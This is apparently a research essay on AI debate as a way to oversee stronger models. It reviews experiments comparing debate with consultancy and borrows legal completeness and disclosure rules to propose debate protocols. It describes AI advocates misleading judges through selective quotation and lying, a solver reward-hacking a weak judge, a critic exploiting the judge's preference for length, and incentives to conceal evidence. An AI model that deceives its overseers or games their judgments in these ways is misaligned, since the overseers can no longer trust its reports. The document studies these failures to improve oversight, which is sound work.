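Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after GPT-4's debates and 80% after its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, which made it less likely to mislead judges as a consultant.

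A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported better results from AI debaters, using similar questions and verified quotations. The experiment generated up to sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

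The team also read the transcripts of every case in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In debates, judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually after choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, they most often erred because they failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the consultant. The two projects therefore agree closely on how selective evidence misleads judges.

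The table compares the experiments that hid the source and measured accuracy.

| Experiment | Judge | Hidden from the judge | Could debaters misstate it? | Accuracy without debaters | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Model | Image | No | 59.4% (random pixels) | Not tested | 88.9% |
| Perez and colleagues, first exam set | People | Passage | No | 52.5% | Not comparable | Up to 73.2% |
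| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | People | Story | Yes, except in quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, GPT-4 debaters | People | Story | Yes, except in quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | People | Story | Yes, except in quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | Model | Story | Yes, except in quotations | 48% | 54% | 76% |

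Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, checked whether these results held for other questions and judges. In three of their nine tasks, a model judge could not see an article that the debaters could quote. Verdicts were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and more accurate than with no help for every judge except the weakest. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. Showing the judge the whole record, where that is possible, is likely to protect it better than a debate about the record.

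### When the adviser picks its own side

Consultancy is an easy comparison for debate to beat, because the experimenter makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. A real AI adviser would more often recommend the answer it thought was right. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at consultancies where the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway. When the judge could not see the article, this adviser chose the right answer on 88% of the questions.

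Judges were about as likely to agree with the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

The adviser's accuracy partly explains this. A judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time, and an opponent has few wrong answers to expose and many correct ones to attack. The opponent is more valuable if researchers use the verdicts to train the adviser, because an adviser that wins approval for wrong answers will learn to give more of them. Catching those answers may then be worth some loss of accuracy on the rest.

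### When the judge can already see the evidence

Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in five other tasks, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone mostly disappeared. With debate, GPT-3.5 was more accurate than it was alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly change, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, was less accurate. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see.

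In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see all the evidence. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither model had to defend an assigned side, so the comparison with consultancy was fairer than in earlier work. The critic could make false claims about the solution, but the judge could check them against the problem and the solution.

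They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Their main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Scores were about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three pairings, and not significantly different in the other two. Where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, often because the critic pointed to something specific, such as an input that made a program fail.

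The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony. There were only five pairings, so this explanation is no more than a reasonable hypothesis. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

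These critics did not have to produce missing evidence, because the judge could have worked out an input that breaks the program with enough skill.

Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, a form of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an automatic checker replaced the judge.

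The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit of 150 or less, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw properly. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

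In this training, the solver and the critic each reasoned privately before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player saw that reasoning. If the solver's reasoning identified a weak step, its solution could still present the step without mentioning the weakness. In mathematics, a good critic can find the weakness again by checking the work, so mathematics is a relatively easy test of whether debate protects against omission.

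### Contested claims and unfamiliar topics

Most questions people want AI systems to help with fall between a story hidden from the judge and a mathematics problem the judge can see in full. The judge knows something about the subject, may be wrong about it, and has not read the relevant sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this situation using 121 factual claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and the researchers gave it relevant sources to cite. It wrote in its own words, so it could describe sources misleadingly as well as choose which to mention.

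Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The change for consultancy was small because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Regrouping the published results by whether the consultant was right shows that correct consultants raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. Consultants moved people by more than 20 points toward whichever answer the experimenter had assigned, much as in the twelve-test example.

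Debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it led by 4.7 points, which could easily have been chance. Consultancy hurt the mainstream group most. When an incorrect consultant disagreed with them, they gave up their correct answer about 60% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues also tried using models as judges. The models were right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% of the time when the researchers had them imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

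The October 2026 experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates had no source text and no system for verifying quotations. A debater defending the false statement could argue that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so the debates tested judges' resistance to false claims at least as much as their resistance to selective evidence.

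People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and did not change meaningfully after consultancies (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so its 16-point gain makes debate look better than the final scores do. The final scores were about nine points apart, and 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

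Model judges gave mixed results:

| Judge, with no belief supplied by the researchers | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance, and its accuracy also dropped after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

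The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it must change an existing belief. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so an honest debater could add little, while a dishonest one could undermine a correct belief. This explanation also fits the earlier experiments, in which model judges gained most when they could not see the story. It does not explain why, among models with similar starting scores, some improved and others got worse.

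### Selection, lying and access to the evidence

None of these experiments isolates how well an opponent protects a judge from selective evidence in an ordinary written debate. Only the digit game and the experiments by Perez and colleagues made lying impossible, but they also prevented debaters from explaining anything. In the story experiments, an opponent could help by exposing a lie or by quoting an omitted passage, and the accuracy figures combine the two effects. The researchers' reading of the wrong verdicts suggests that omission mattered a great deal, but they did not test debaters who could omit evidence but not lie.

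In every experiment that hid a source from the judge, both debaters could consult it, which is the favourable case in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis. None of the experiments tested how much of the protection remains when only one debater can consult the source.

The questions also differ from the twelve-test example. Each had one right answer, and judges scored well by choosing it, whereas the right response to the twelve tests is to stay undecided. Judges' confidence ratings offer some indirect evidence that they might not stay undecided when they should. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

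The debaters' own beliefs may affect the results too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and found them more persuasive when they defended a position they already held. Most experiments assign the wrong answer to a model that probably knows it is wrong, so they may underestimate how persuasive an advocate is when it sincerely believes its answer and leaves out contrary evidence it considers unimportant. Carro and colleagues also found that judges favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, although Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found no clear effect of turn order on factual questions. If the effect is real, having the last word will help an opponent who restores missing evidence, but it will also help one who misuses that advantage.

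A direct experiment could use files of real test results that debaters can show and explain but not alter. One group of judges would see the complete file, and a second would hear a single advocate. The other two groups would hear debates. The opponent would have the complete file in one debate, and in the other would have only the results already shown but could warn that there might be more. Some files would contain nothing beyond what the advocate showed, so that judges could not score well by distrusting every advocate. Researchers would compare each judge's confidence with the confidence that the complete file supports. The difference between the two debate groups would show how much protection depends on the opponent having the missing evidence.

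## Can a completeness rule stop misleading excerpts?

In the debate experiments that hid a story from the judge, software confirmed that a debater's quotations were genuine, but the debater still chose where each one began and ended. Trial lawyers have the same freedom with letters, interviews and confessions. American courts limit this freedom with the rule of completeness, which lets an opponent insist that the judge or jury hear the rest of a partly quoted statement right away. A similar rule could work well in AI debate if the missing words are in the same document as the quotation, but it would do little about a fact recorded somewhere else.

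### What the federal rule requires

The federal version is Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the current text, which U.S. Courts publishes, it works like this:

1. One party introduces all or part of a statement.
2. A party on the other side may require the introduction of any other part, or of any other statement.
3. The added material must be something "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".
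4. The fact-finder hears it at that point in the trial, so the opponent does not have to wait for its own turn to present evidence.
5. The opponent may do all this over a hearsay objection.

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it, but they make an exception for a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them. A prosecutor can therefore introduce a defendant's confession, but the defendant normally cannot introduce his own earlier claims of innocence.

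A December 2023 amendment let opponents override a hearsay objection and extended the rule to oral statements that nobody wrote down or recorded. An opponent who relies on such a statement still needs admissible evidence that the speaker said it.

### A confession with half of it missing

The drafting committee's note on the amendment, reprinted in *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023), gives an example. A man on trial for murder has admitted that he owned the murder weapon, but said in the same statement that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecutor introduces only the admission of ownership, jurors will think he admitted owning the gun at the time of the crime.

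Before 2023, some courts would have let the prosecutor block the rest of the sentence as hearsay. The committee decided that a party who distorts a statement gives up the right to object to the correction. It also decided that jurors may treat the added words as evidence that the sale happened, because those words correct the false impression only if they are true. In other cases the added words are useful even if false, for instance when they show what someone had heard before acting.

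Grimm, a federal trial judge, used the same hypothetical in his opinion in *United States v. Bailey* (2017). Bailey himself faced charges that included illegal possession of machine guns. Prosecutors planned to use parts of his recorded interviews and wanted to stop his lawyer from bringing out other parts that might help him. Grimm could not rule on particular passages until he knew which ones the prosecutors would choose, so he set out nine questions from a legal treatise for deciding what fairness requires. The table applies them to the man who sold his gun.

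| Question for the judge | The sold gun |
|---|---|
| Do the missing words change the meaning? | Yes, they change what he admitted |
| Does the excerpt mislead without them? | Yes, it suggests he still had the gun |
| Would another remedy work, such as an instruction or later evidence? | Perhaps in part |
| How much more does the jury need to hear? | A few words |
| How strong is the omitted part compared with the quoted part? | Strong enough to remove most of the admission's force |
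| How long would the correction otherwise wait? | Until cross-examination, or until the defence presents its case |
| How important is the fact at issue? | Very, since it links him to the weapon |
| How much would completion disrupt the prosecution's case? | Hardly at all |
| Does it affect constitutional rights? | Yes, because he might otherwise have to testify |

The last question arises only in criminal trials. If the court keeps out the rest of the statement, the defendant can either leave the false impression in place or give up his right to silence and testify to correct it, after the prosecution has finished. Grimm called this "a high price to pay to correct misleading information".

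The fairness test also excludes many statements. Suppose a prosecutor introduces a suspect's admission to owning a gun, and the defence asks to include the suspect's earlier denial. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), as Capra and Richter (2020) describe it, a federal appeals court refused a request like this because leaving out the denial did not distort the later confession. The denial contradicts the admission but does not change its meaning, as adding "I sold it" to "I owned it" would. The committee endorsed this approach, writing that a statement does not qualify just because it is relevant and contradicts what the other side introduced.

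### Why courts disagreed, and what is still unsettled

Capra, who was the committee's reporter, and Richter complained that courts had applied the rule inconsistently and unfairly since its adoption in 1975. The original text did not mention hearsay. Some courts concluded that the rule affected only timing, so an opponent could use it to introduce admissible evidence sooner but not to admit evidence that other rules excluded. Others reasoned that the rule could not serve its purpose unless it sometimes admitted such evidence. Courts also disagreed about unrecorded conversations. The text did not cover them, but some judges still let opponents introduce the missing parts, relying on older case law or their general power to control how lawyers present evidence.

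Prosecutors had a serious argument for the stricter reading. When the committee considered an amendment in 2002, the Justice Department warned that defence lawyers would make bogus claims about context to get inadmissible evidence before the jury. Grimm acknowledged the risk but thought the fairness test could deal with it, provided judges required that the excerpt be clearly misleading and admitted only what was essential to correct it.

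Not all state courts have followed the federal change. Pennsylvania's official comment used to describe the state's rule as identical to the federal one. According to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Committee on Rules of Evidence's *Adoption Report* (2025), the court has amended the comment to list the differences. One is that the state's rule does not address hearsay objections (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2025). The Vermont Supreme Court's *Order Promulgating Amendments to Rule 106 of the Vermont Rules of Evidence* (2025) adopted half of the federal change. The amended rule lets a party complete a statement over a hearsay objection, but only if the statement is written or recorded.

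The amendment also did not fully settle how much of a statement fairness requires. In *Two Rules of Completeness*, Bouck (2025) traces two competing standards back to nineteenth-century English cases. Under the broad standard, if a lawyer asks about part of a conversation, the other party may introduce everything it said in that conversation about the subject of the lawsuit. Under the narrow standard, the other party may add only what qualifies or explains the part already quoted. American courts have mostly preferred the narrow standard, but the broad one still applies in some courts. In military courts, if the prosecution introduces part of a confession, the defence may introduce the rest. Georgia gives the other side a right to the whole admission and the conversation connected with it.

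The choice of standard can matter a great deal. In *United States v. Williston* (2017), prosecutors played parts of a videotaped interview to show that a murder suspect looked unnatural and remorseless. The trial judge excluded other parts, in which he was crying, and an appeals court upheld the decision under the narrow standard. The judge had also offered to play the entire recording, but the defence declined because it contained other damaging statements, which shows that a right to the whole record helps little when the whole record would also hurt the defendant.

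Bouck argues that the federal rule's fairness wording allows the broad standard, and that state courts should adopt that standard. He points out that the Justice Department tried and failed to limit the original rule to passages from the same document on the same subject. But in its 2023 note, the committee described the rule as applying only in "narrow circumstances" where a party has created a false impression, to which Bouck replies that such notes are not law.

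Bouck also relies on *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), which involved a misleading excerpt. Rainey's wife had died in the crash of a Navy aircraft, and he had written a letter arguing that the aircraft lost power. At trial, the defence questioned him about two passages in the letter that seemed to suggest pilot error. When his own lawyer asked about the letter's main conclusion, the trial judge did not let him answer. The Supreme Court held that the rest of the letter was admissible because it was relevant, so the Court did not need to explore Rule 106. Bouck infers that Rule 106 must cover more than this kind of correction. That inference seems weak, because the Court expressly left the rule's scope open.

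### Summaries of large records

A party can also mislead by summarising. Rule 1006 lets a party offer a summary, chart or calculation in place of writings, recordings or photographs that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, such as ten years of invoices. As the main safeguard, that party must make the originals or copies available for the other parties to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place.

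The December 2024 amendment made clear that such a summary is evidence in its own right, whether or not the court has also admitted the underlying records. Some judges had been telling jurors that these summaries were not evidence. The committee expected that in most cases the summary might be the only thing the fact-finder looked at, which makes the opponent's access to the records even more important. A judge can still exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary as too likely to mislead the jury. A new Rule 107, effective the same day, covers diagrams and other aids that only help to explain evidence. These are not evidence, and jurors normally may not take them into the jury room.

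The same distinction would be useful in AI debate. A debater that summarises a thousand log files could be required to list the files and give its opponent access to them, or else the judge would treat the summary as argument. This rule would expose miscounts and any files left out of the set the debater claimed to summarise. But the debater would still choose the set, so a chart headed "Results of tests 1 to 6" could be accurate, with all six reports open to inspection, and still leave out tests 7 to 12.

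### What a verified quotation proves

The story debates already have a rule about quotations, but it checks only the wording. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters put quotation tags around any words they took from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

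This check is valuable. The researchers ran versions in which debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. So in these stories, a debater's own words seem to have hurt accuracy more than its choice of quotations did. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

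However, a match shows only that certain words appear in the source in a certain order. Suppose a story contains the line "The captain saved us all, said the cook, who was lying." A debater could quote "The captain saved us all", and the program would verify it. Because the program removes punctuation, it would also verify "No money was missing" when the character actually says "No. Money was missing".

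The opponent can answer a misleading excerpt by quoting the missing words, but this uses up its own limited space. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* limited debaters to 150 words per argument. When debaters write simultaneously, the opponent also can't answer until the next round, and can't answer at all if the excerpt first appears in the last round. The drafters of the original Rule 106 worried about this kind of delay.

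### A completion procedure for AI debate

A rule modelled on Rule 106 could remove both the cost and the delay:

1. Each quotation carries its exact location in the source, so that both debaters can find the surrounding text.
2. The system holds back each turn from the judge until the opponent has read it.
3. The opponent may attach more text from the same source. It explains in one sentence what false impression the excerpt creates and how the attached text corrects it.
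4. The debater who used the quotation accepts the addition or objects. If it objects, a neutral checker with access to the source decides whether the excerpt misleads without the addition, and cuts the addition down to what is needed.
5. The judge sees the quotation and the added text together as one passage. The added words do not count against the opponent's length limit.

A completeness rule would work better in AI debate than in court in one respect. Jurors often hear an excerpt before anyone can object to it, but an AI judge, or a person reading a transcript, never has to see the excerpt without its context. The judge also should not see the argument about the excerpt, because jurors in the studies that Steblay and colleagues reviewed seemed to give disputed evidence more weight once a trial judge had admitted it.

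The Justice Department's worry about bogus claims applies here too. If additions don't count toward the length limit, a debater could use them to insert passages that merely help its case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were weaker, so padding might win debates. To deter this, a designer could count rejected additions toward the length limit of the debater who proposed them. Accepted additions could count toward the limit of the debater who used the misleading excerpt, which would give debaters a reason to quote fairly.

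These dangers are another reason to prefer the narrow standard. Under the broad one, an opponent could attach everything in the source about the question, and the judge would have to read most of the source. If the source is short enough for that to be practical, the designer should show the judge the whole source.

A checker would have to apply the narrow standard. This job is easier than the judge's, because the opponent has already found the passage and the checker only has to compare it with the excerpt. But checking can still require expertise. A footnote about how a laboratory calibrated its instruments might completely undermine a result or make no difference to it, and a checker who did not know the field could not tell which. If correcting an excerpt would take several pages, the checker could remove it instead. Grimm similarly recommended that judges who lacked the power to admit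 the missing words exclude the excerpt if it would unfairly prejudice the defendant or mislead the jury.

Completion also depends on the opponent noticing what is missing, so extra space does not help a debater that has not found the relevant passage. A defendant usually remembers what he told the police, but a debater has to search a long text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, debaters defending the right answer often failed to use a passage that would have proved it.

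In consultancy, there is no opponent to look for missing context. Software could automatically show a few sentences on either side of each quotation. This would reveal that the cook was lying or that the defendant had sold the gun, but it would miss a qualification forty pages later.

### One report or twelve

The twelve-test example shows where the procedure works and where it fails. Suppose a judge takes results at face value, an advocate quotes six favourable ones, and the opponent has room for only three in its own turn. The table shows the judge's confidence in the claim. The correct confidence is 50%.

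| Where the six unfavourable results are | Without completion | With completion |
|---|---|---|
| In the same report as the favourable ones | 77% | 50% |
| In six separate reports that both debaters have | 77% | 77% |
| In six separate reports that only the advocate has | 92% | 92% |

In the first case, the advocate quotes the top half of a table of twelve results from a single laboratory report. The program verifies the quotation. The opponent then attaches the bottom half and explains that the excerpt makes the tests look uniformly favourable. Even a checker who knows nothing about the product can see that the opponent is right.

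In the other two cases, the laboratory wrote a separate report on each test. The advocate can quote all six favourable reports in full, so there is nothing to complete. Rule 106 also covers "any other statement", and an opponent might argue that fairness requires the judge to see the other reports at the same time. But the report on test 3 describes that test accurately, and the report on test 9 does not change the meaning of the report on test 3. Under the committee's approach, the report on test 9 is just contrary evidence, and an opponent who has it must present it in the ordinary way, within the ordinary limits.

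A designer could make an exception for cross-references. Bouck notes that the older case law commonly let a party add a separate statement if the quoted one referred to it, even implicitly. If the report on test 3 said "see also tests 7 to 12", the opponent could attach those reports without using its own space, and the judge's confidence would return to 50%. If only the advocate had them, the opponent would know from the reference what to ask for, but this procedure would not require the advocate to hand them over.

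## Can advocates be made to disclose what hurts their case?

A disclosure duty obliges a party to hand over relevant material even if it hurts that party's case, so, unlike a completeness rule, it could bring out six unfavourable reports that only the advocate has. Courts impose such duties on prosecutors and on parties to civil lawsuits, with mixed results. The duties work badly when the party with the evidence decides for itself what to hand over and loses little if someone later finds the rest. AI debate could avoid the first problem, because software can record everything a debater opens, searches for or runs.

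### What prosecutors have to hand over

The American rule for criminal cases comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said his companion, Donald Boblit, did the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see what Boblit had told the police. The prosecution showed him several statements but held back one in which Boblit admitted the killing. A jury sentenced Brady to death. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later decisions dropped the condition that the defence must have asked for the evidence.

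How much prosecutors must disclose depends on the word "material". Under *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different had the defence received it. An appeals court can apply this test using the trial transcript, but a prosecutor has to apply it to their own case before the trial, without knowing what the defence will argue and after already deciding that the defendant is guilty. To someone that sure of the case, a report pointing to another suspect will look like a false lead that could not change the result. Justice Marshall objected in his dissent that the test encourages prosecutors to gamble that the evidence they withhold will turn out not to matter.

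*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) tightened the rule in two ways. Prosecutors must find out what evidence the police hold that helps the defence, so they cannot excuse a failure to disclose it by saying the police never told them. Courts must also consider the withheld evidence as a whole, not one item at a time. The twelve-test example shows why the second requirement matters. A jury that has seen only the six favourable results is 92% confident. Adding any one of the six unfavourable results lowers that to 88%, which would rarely change a verdict. Adding all six lowers it to 50%.

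Some places require prosecutors to disclose favourable evidence without first predicting whether it would change the verdict. In England and Wales, they must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. Since 2014, Texas has required them to hand over information that tends to negate guilt. Texas passed that law after Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him. The prosecution had not given his lawyers a transcript in which his mother-in-law told police that the couple's three-year-old son had described the attack and said his father was not there.

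### When a witness says something false

Prosecutors have a stricter duty if their own witness gives false testimony. In *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that duty in a death penalty case. Justin Sneed had beaten a motel owner to death and testified that the motel's manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him thousands of dollars to do it. Sneed avoided the death penalty in return for testifying, and his account was the only direct evidence against Glossip.

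At Glossip's second trial, Sneed said he had never seen a psychiatrist and had received lithium in jail after asking for cold medicine. In fact, a jail psychiatrist had prescribed it for bipolar disorder. The prosecutor's notes from a conversation with Sneed before the trial mentioned "lithium" and a "Dr. Trumpet". Dr. Trombka, a psychiatrist, was the only person at the jail who could prescribe lithium, so the Court inferred that the prosecutor knew the truth and let the false answer stand.

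Oklahoma's attorney general agreed that Glossip should have a new trial, but the state's highest criminal court refused, partly because the defence knew or should have known that Sneed was taking lithium. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must correct false testimony whatever the defence knows. The standard for false testimony also favours the defendant more than the *Bagley* test does. He needs to show only a reasonable likelihood that the testimony could have affected the jury, and the prosecution ordinarily has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the testimony did no harm. Glossip won five to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Glossip v. Oklahoma*. The defence lawyer Angela Reaney reports that Oklahoma has chosen to try him again for murder, this time without seeking the death penalty.

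This duty arises only when someone has made a false statement. If nobody had asked Sneed about his medication, the prosecution would have had nothing to correct, and Glossip would have had to rely on *Brady*. The Federal Docket's *Glossip v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, February 2025)* (2025) recounts that he also made a *Brady* argument, but the Court decided the case on the false testimony. The evidence came out nearly two decades after the trial, when the state released eight boxes of documents it had withheld.

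### What exonerations show about concealment

*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, a 2020 report by the National Registry of Exonerations, examined the registry's first 2,400 cases of Americans who were convicted and later officially cleared because of new evidence of innocence. Official misconduct contributed to 54% of these convictions. The most common kind was concealing evidence that favoured the defendant, which happened in 44% of the cases.

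These numbers are large, but they do not measure how often prosecutors conceal evidence. The registry contains no cases in which a court convicted a guilty person, and none in which disclosure worked and the jury acquitted. Concealment also affects which cases reach the list. The discovery of a hidden police report often frees a prisoner, so concealment may be more common among exonerations than among wrongful convictions in general. But if the report stays hidden, an innocent person may stay in prison and never appear in the data. Murder cases dominate the list, partly because lawyers and campaigners put more work into cases with long sentences. Concealment also does not prove that the jury would have acquitted if it had known about the evidence.

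The registry's report is still good evidence that *Brady* fails in many serious cases, and that it can take years for anyone to notice.

### Civil lawsuits

In American civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 requires each side to identify at the start, without waiting for a request, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. An opponent generally has to ask for anything unfavourable. The opponent can demand any relevant material except what the law protects, such as confidential legal advice, as long as the effort is proportionate to what is at stake.

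Under a 1993 version of the rule, the first stage required parties to volunteer information relevant to the disputed facts, whichever side it helped. Justice Scalia objected that this would put an "intolerable strain" on lawyers' duty to their clients, and a 2000 amendment narrowed the requirement to material that supports a party's own case. A company that ran twelve tests can therefore start by naming only the six that favour it. If the other side asks for all test results, the company has to produce the rest.

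Under Rule 37, a judge can penalise a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence by treating the disputed facts as proved against it, stopping it from making certain arguments, or deciding the whole case for its opponent. Another part of the rule bars a party from using evidence that it failed to disclose, but the committee that drafted this provision noted that excluding evidence does not deter a party that wants to hide it. If electronic records are lost, a judge can also tell jurors to infer that the records would have hurt the case of the party that lost them, under the strict conditions of Rule 37(e).

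The English commercial courts require more disclosure under Practice Direction 57AD, which became permanent in 2022. Each party must disclose "known adverse documents" even without a request or court order. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages the party's own version of events, or supports the opponent's. A company must ask the people responsible for the events in dispute about such documents, and take reasonable steps to ask those who have left.

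This test is easier to apply honestly than *Bagley*'s, because it concerns what the document contains rather than what a jury would have done with it. But the duty covers only documents the party already knows about, so a company that suspects its test results would be bad has a reason not to look for them.

### The Post Office and its computer system

The worst recent failure of disclosure in Britain involved Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu that the Post Office used in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office had brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself. In those cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and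 the prosecutor, and it decided what to disclose.

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. Subpostmasters knew that the figures looked wrong but could not see why. The law made this worse, because since 2000 English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters who were prosecuted had to produce that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. The presumption therefore counted missing evidence against the defendants, whereas the arbitrator in Shin's model counts silence against the party that probably has the evidence.

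Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about problems with Horizon. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had made the accounts of about 40 branches differ from those in the central system. Their notes recorded a concern that if more people learned about the bug, it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The jury convicted Misra without hearing about the bug, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

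In July 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given courts statements that left out bugs he knew about in the Horizon software, and that the Post Office had breached its duties as a prosecutor. Weeks later, Clarke wrote again after hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of weekly meetings about Horizon's faults. Convicted subpostmasters did not receive his first advice until late 2020, during their appeals. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose properly, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in 2024.

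The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

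An error log existed the whole time but did not protect the defendants, because the organisations that held it chose who could read it. In the later civil case, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the log, disputing that it was relevant or under its control.

### When concealment pays

A simple calculation helps to explain why disclosure duties fail. Let *G* be what a party expects to gain by concealing evidence, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *L* what the party loses if they do. A party that cares only about its reward will conceal if

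*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a debater scores one point for each percentage point of the judge's final confidence in its side. It scores 50 if the judge sees all twelve results and 92 if it hides the six unfavourable ones, so *G* is 42. *L* is 92 minus the debater's score if it is caught. To remove the incentive to hide results, *p* must be at least 42/*L*.

| What happens to a debater caught concealing | Final score | *L* | Detection rate needed |
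|---|---|---|---|
| The debate starts again with the full record | 50 | 42 | 100% |
| It scores nothing | 0 | 92 | 46% |
| It scores nothing and loses a further 100 points | −100 | 192 | 22% |
| It scores nothing and loses a further 400 points | −400 | 492 | 9% |

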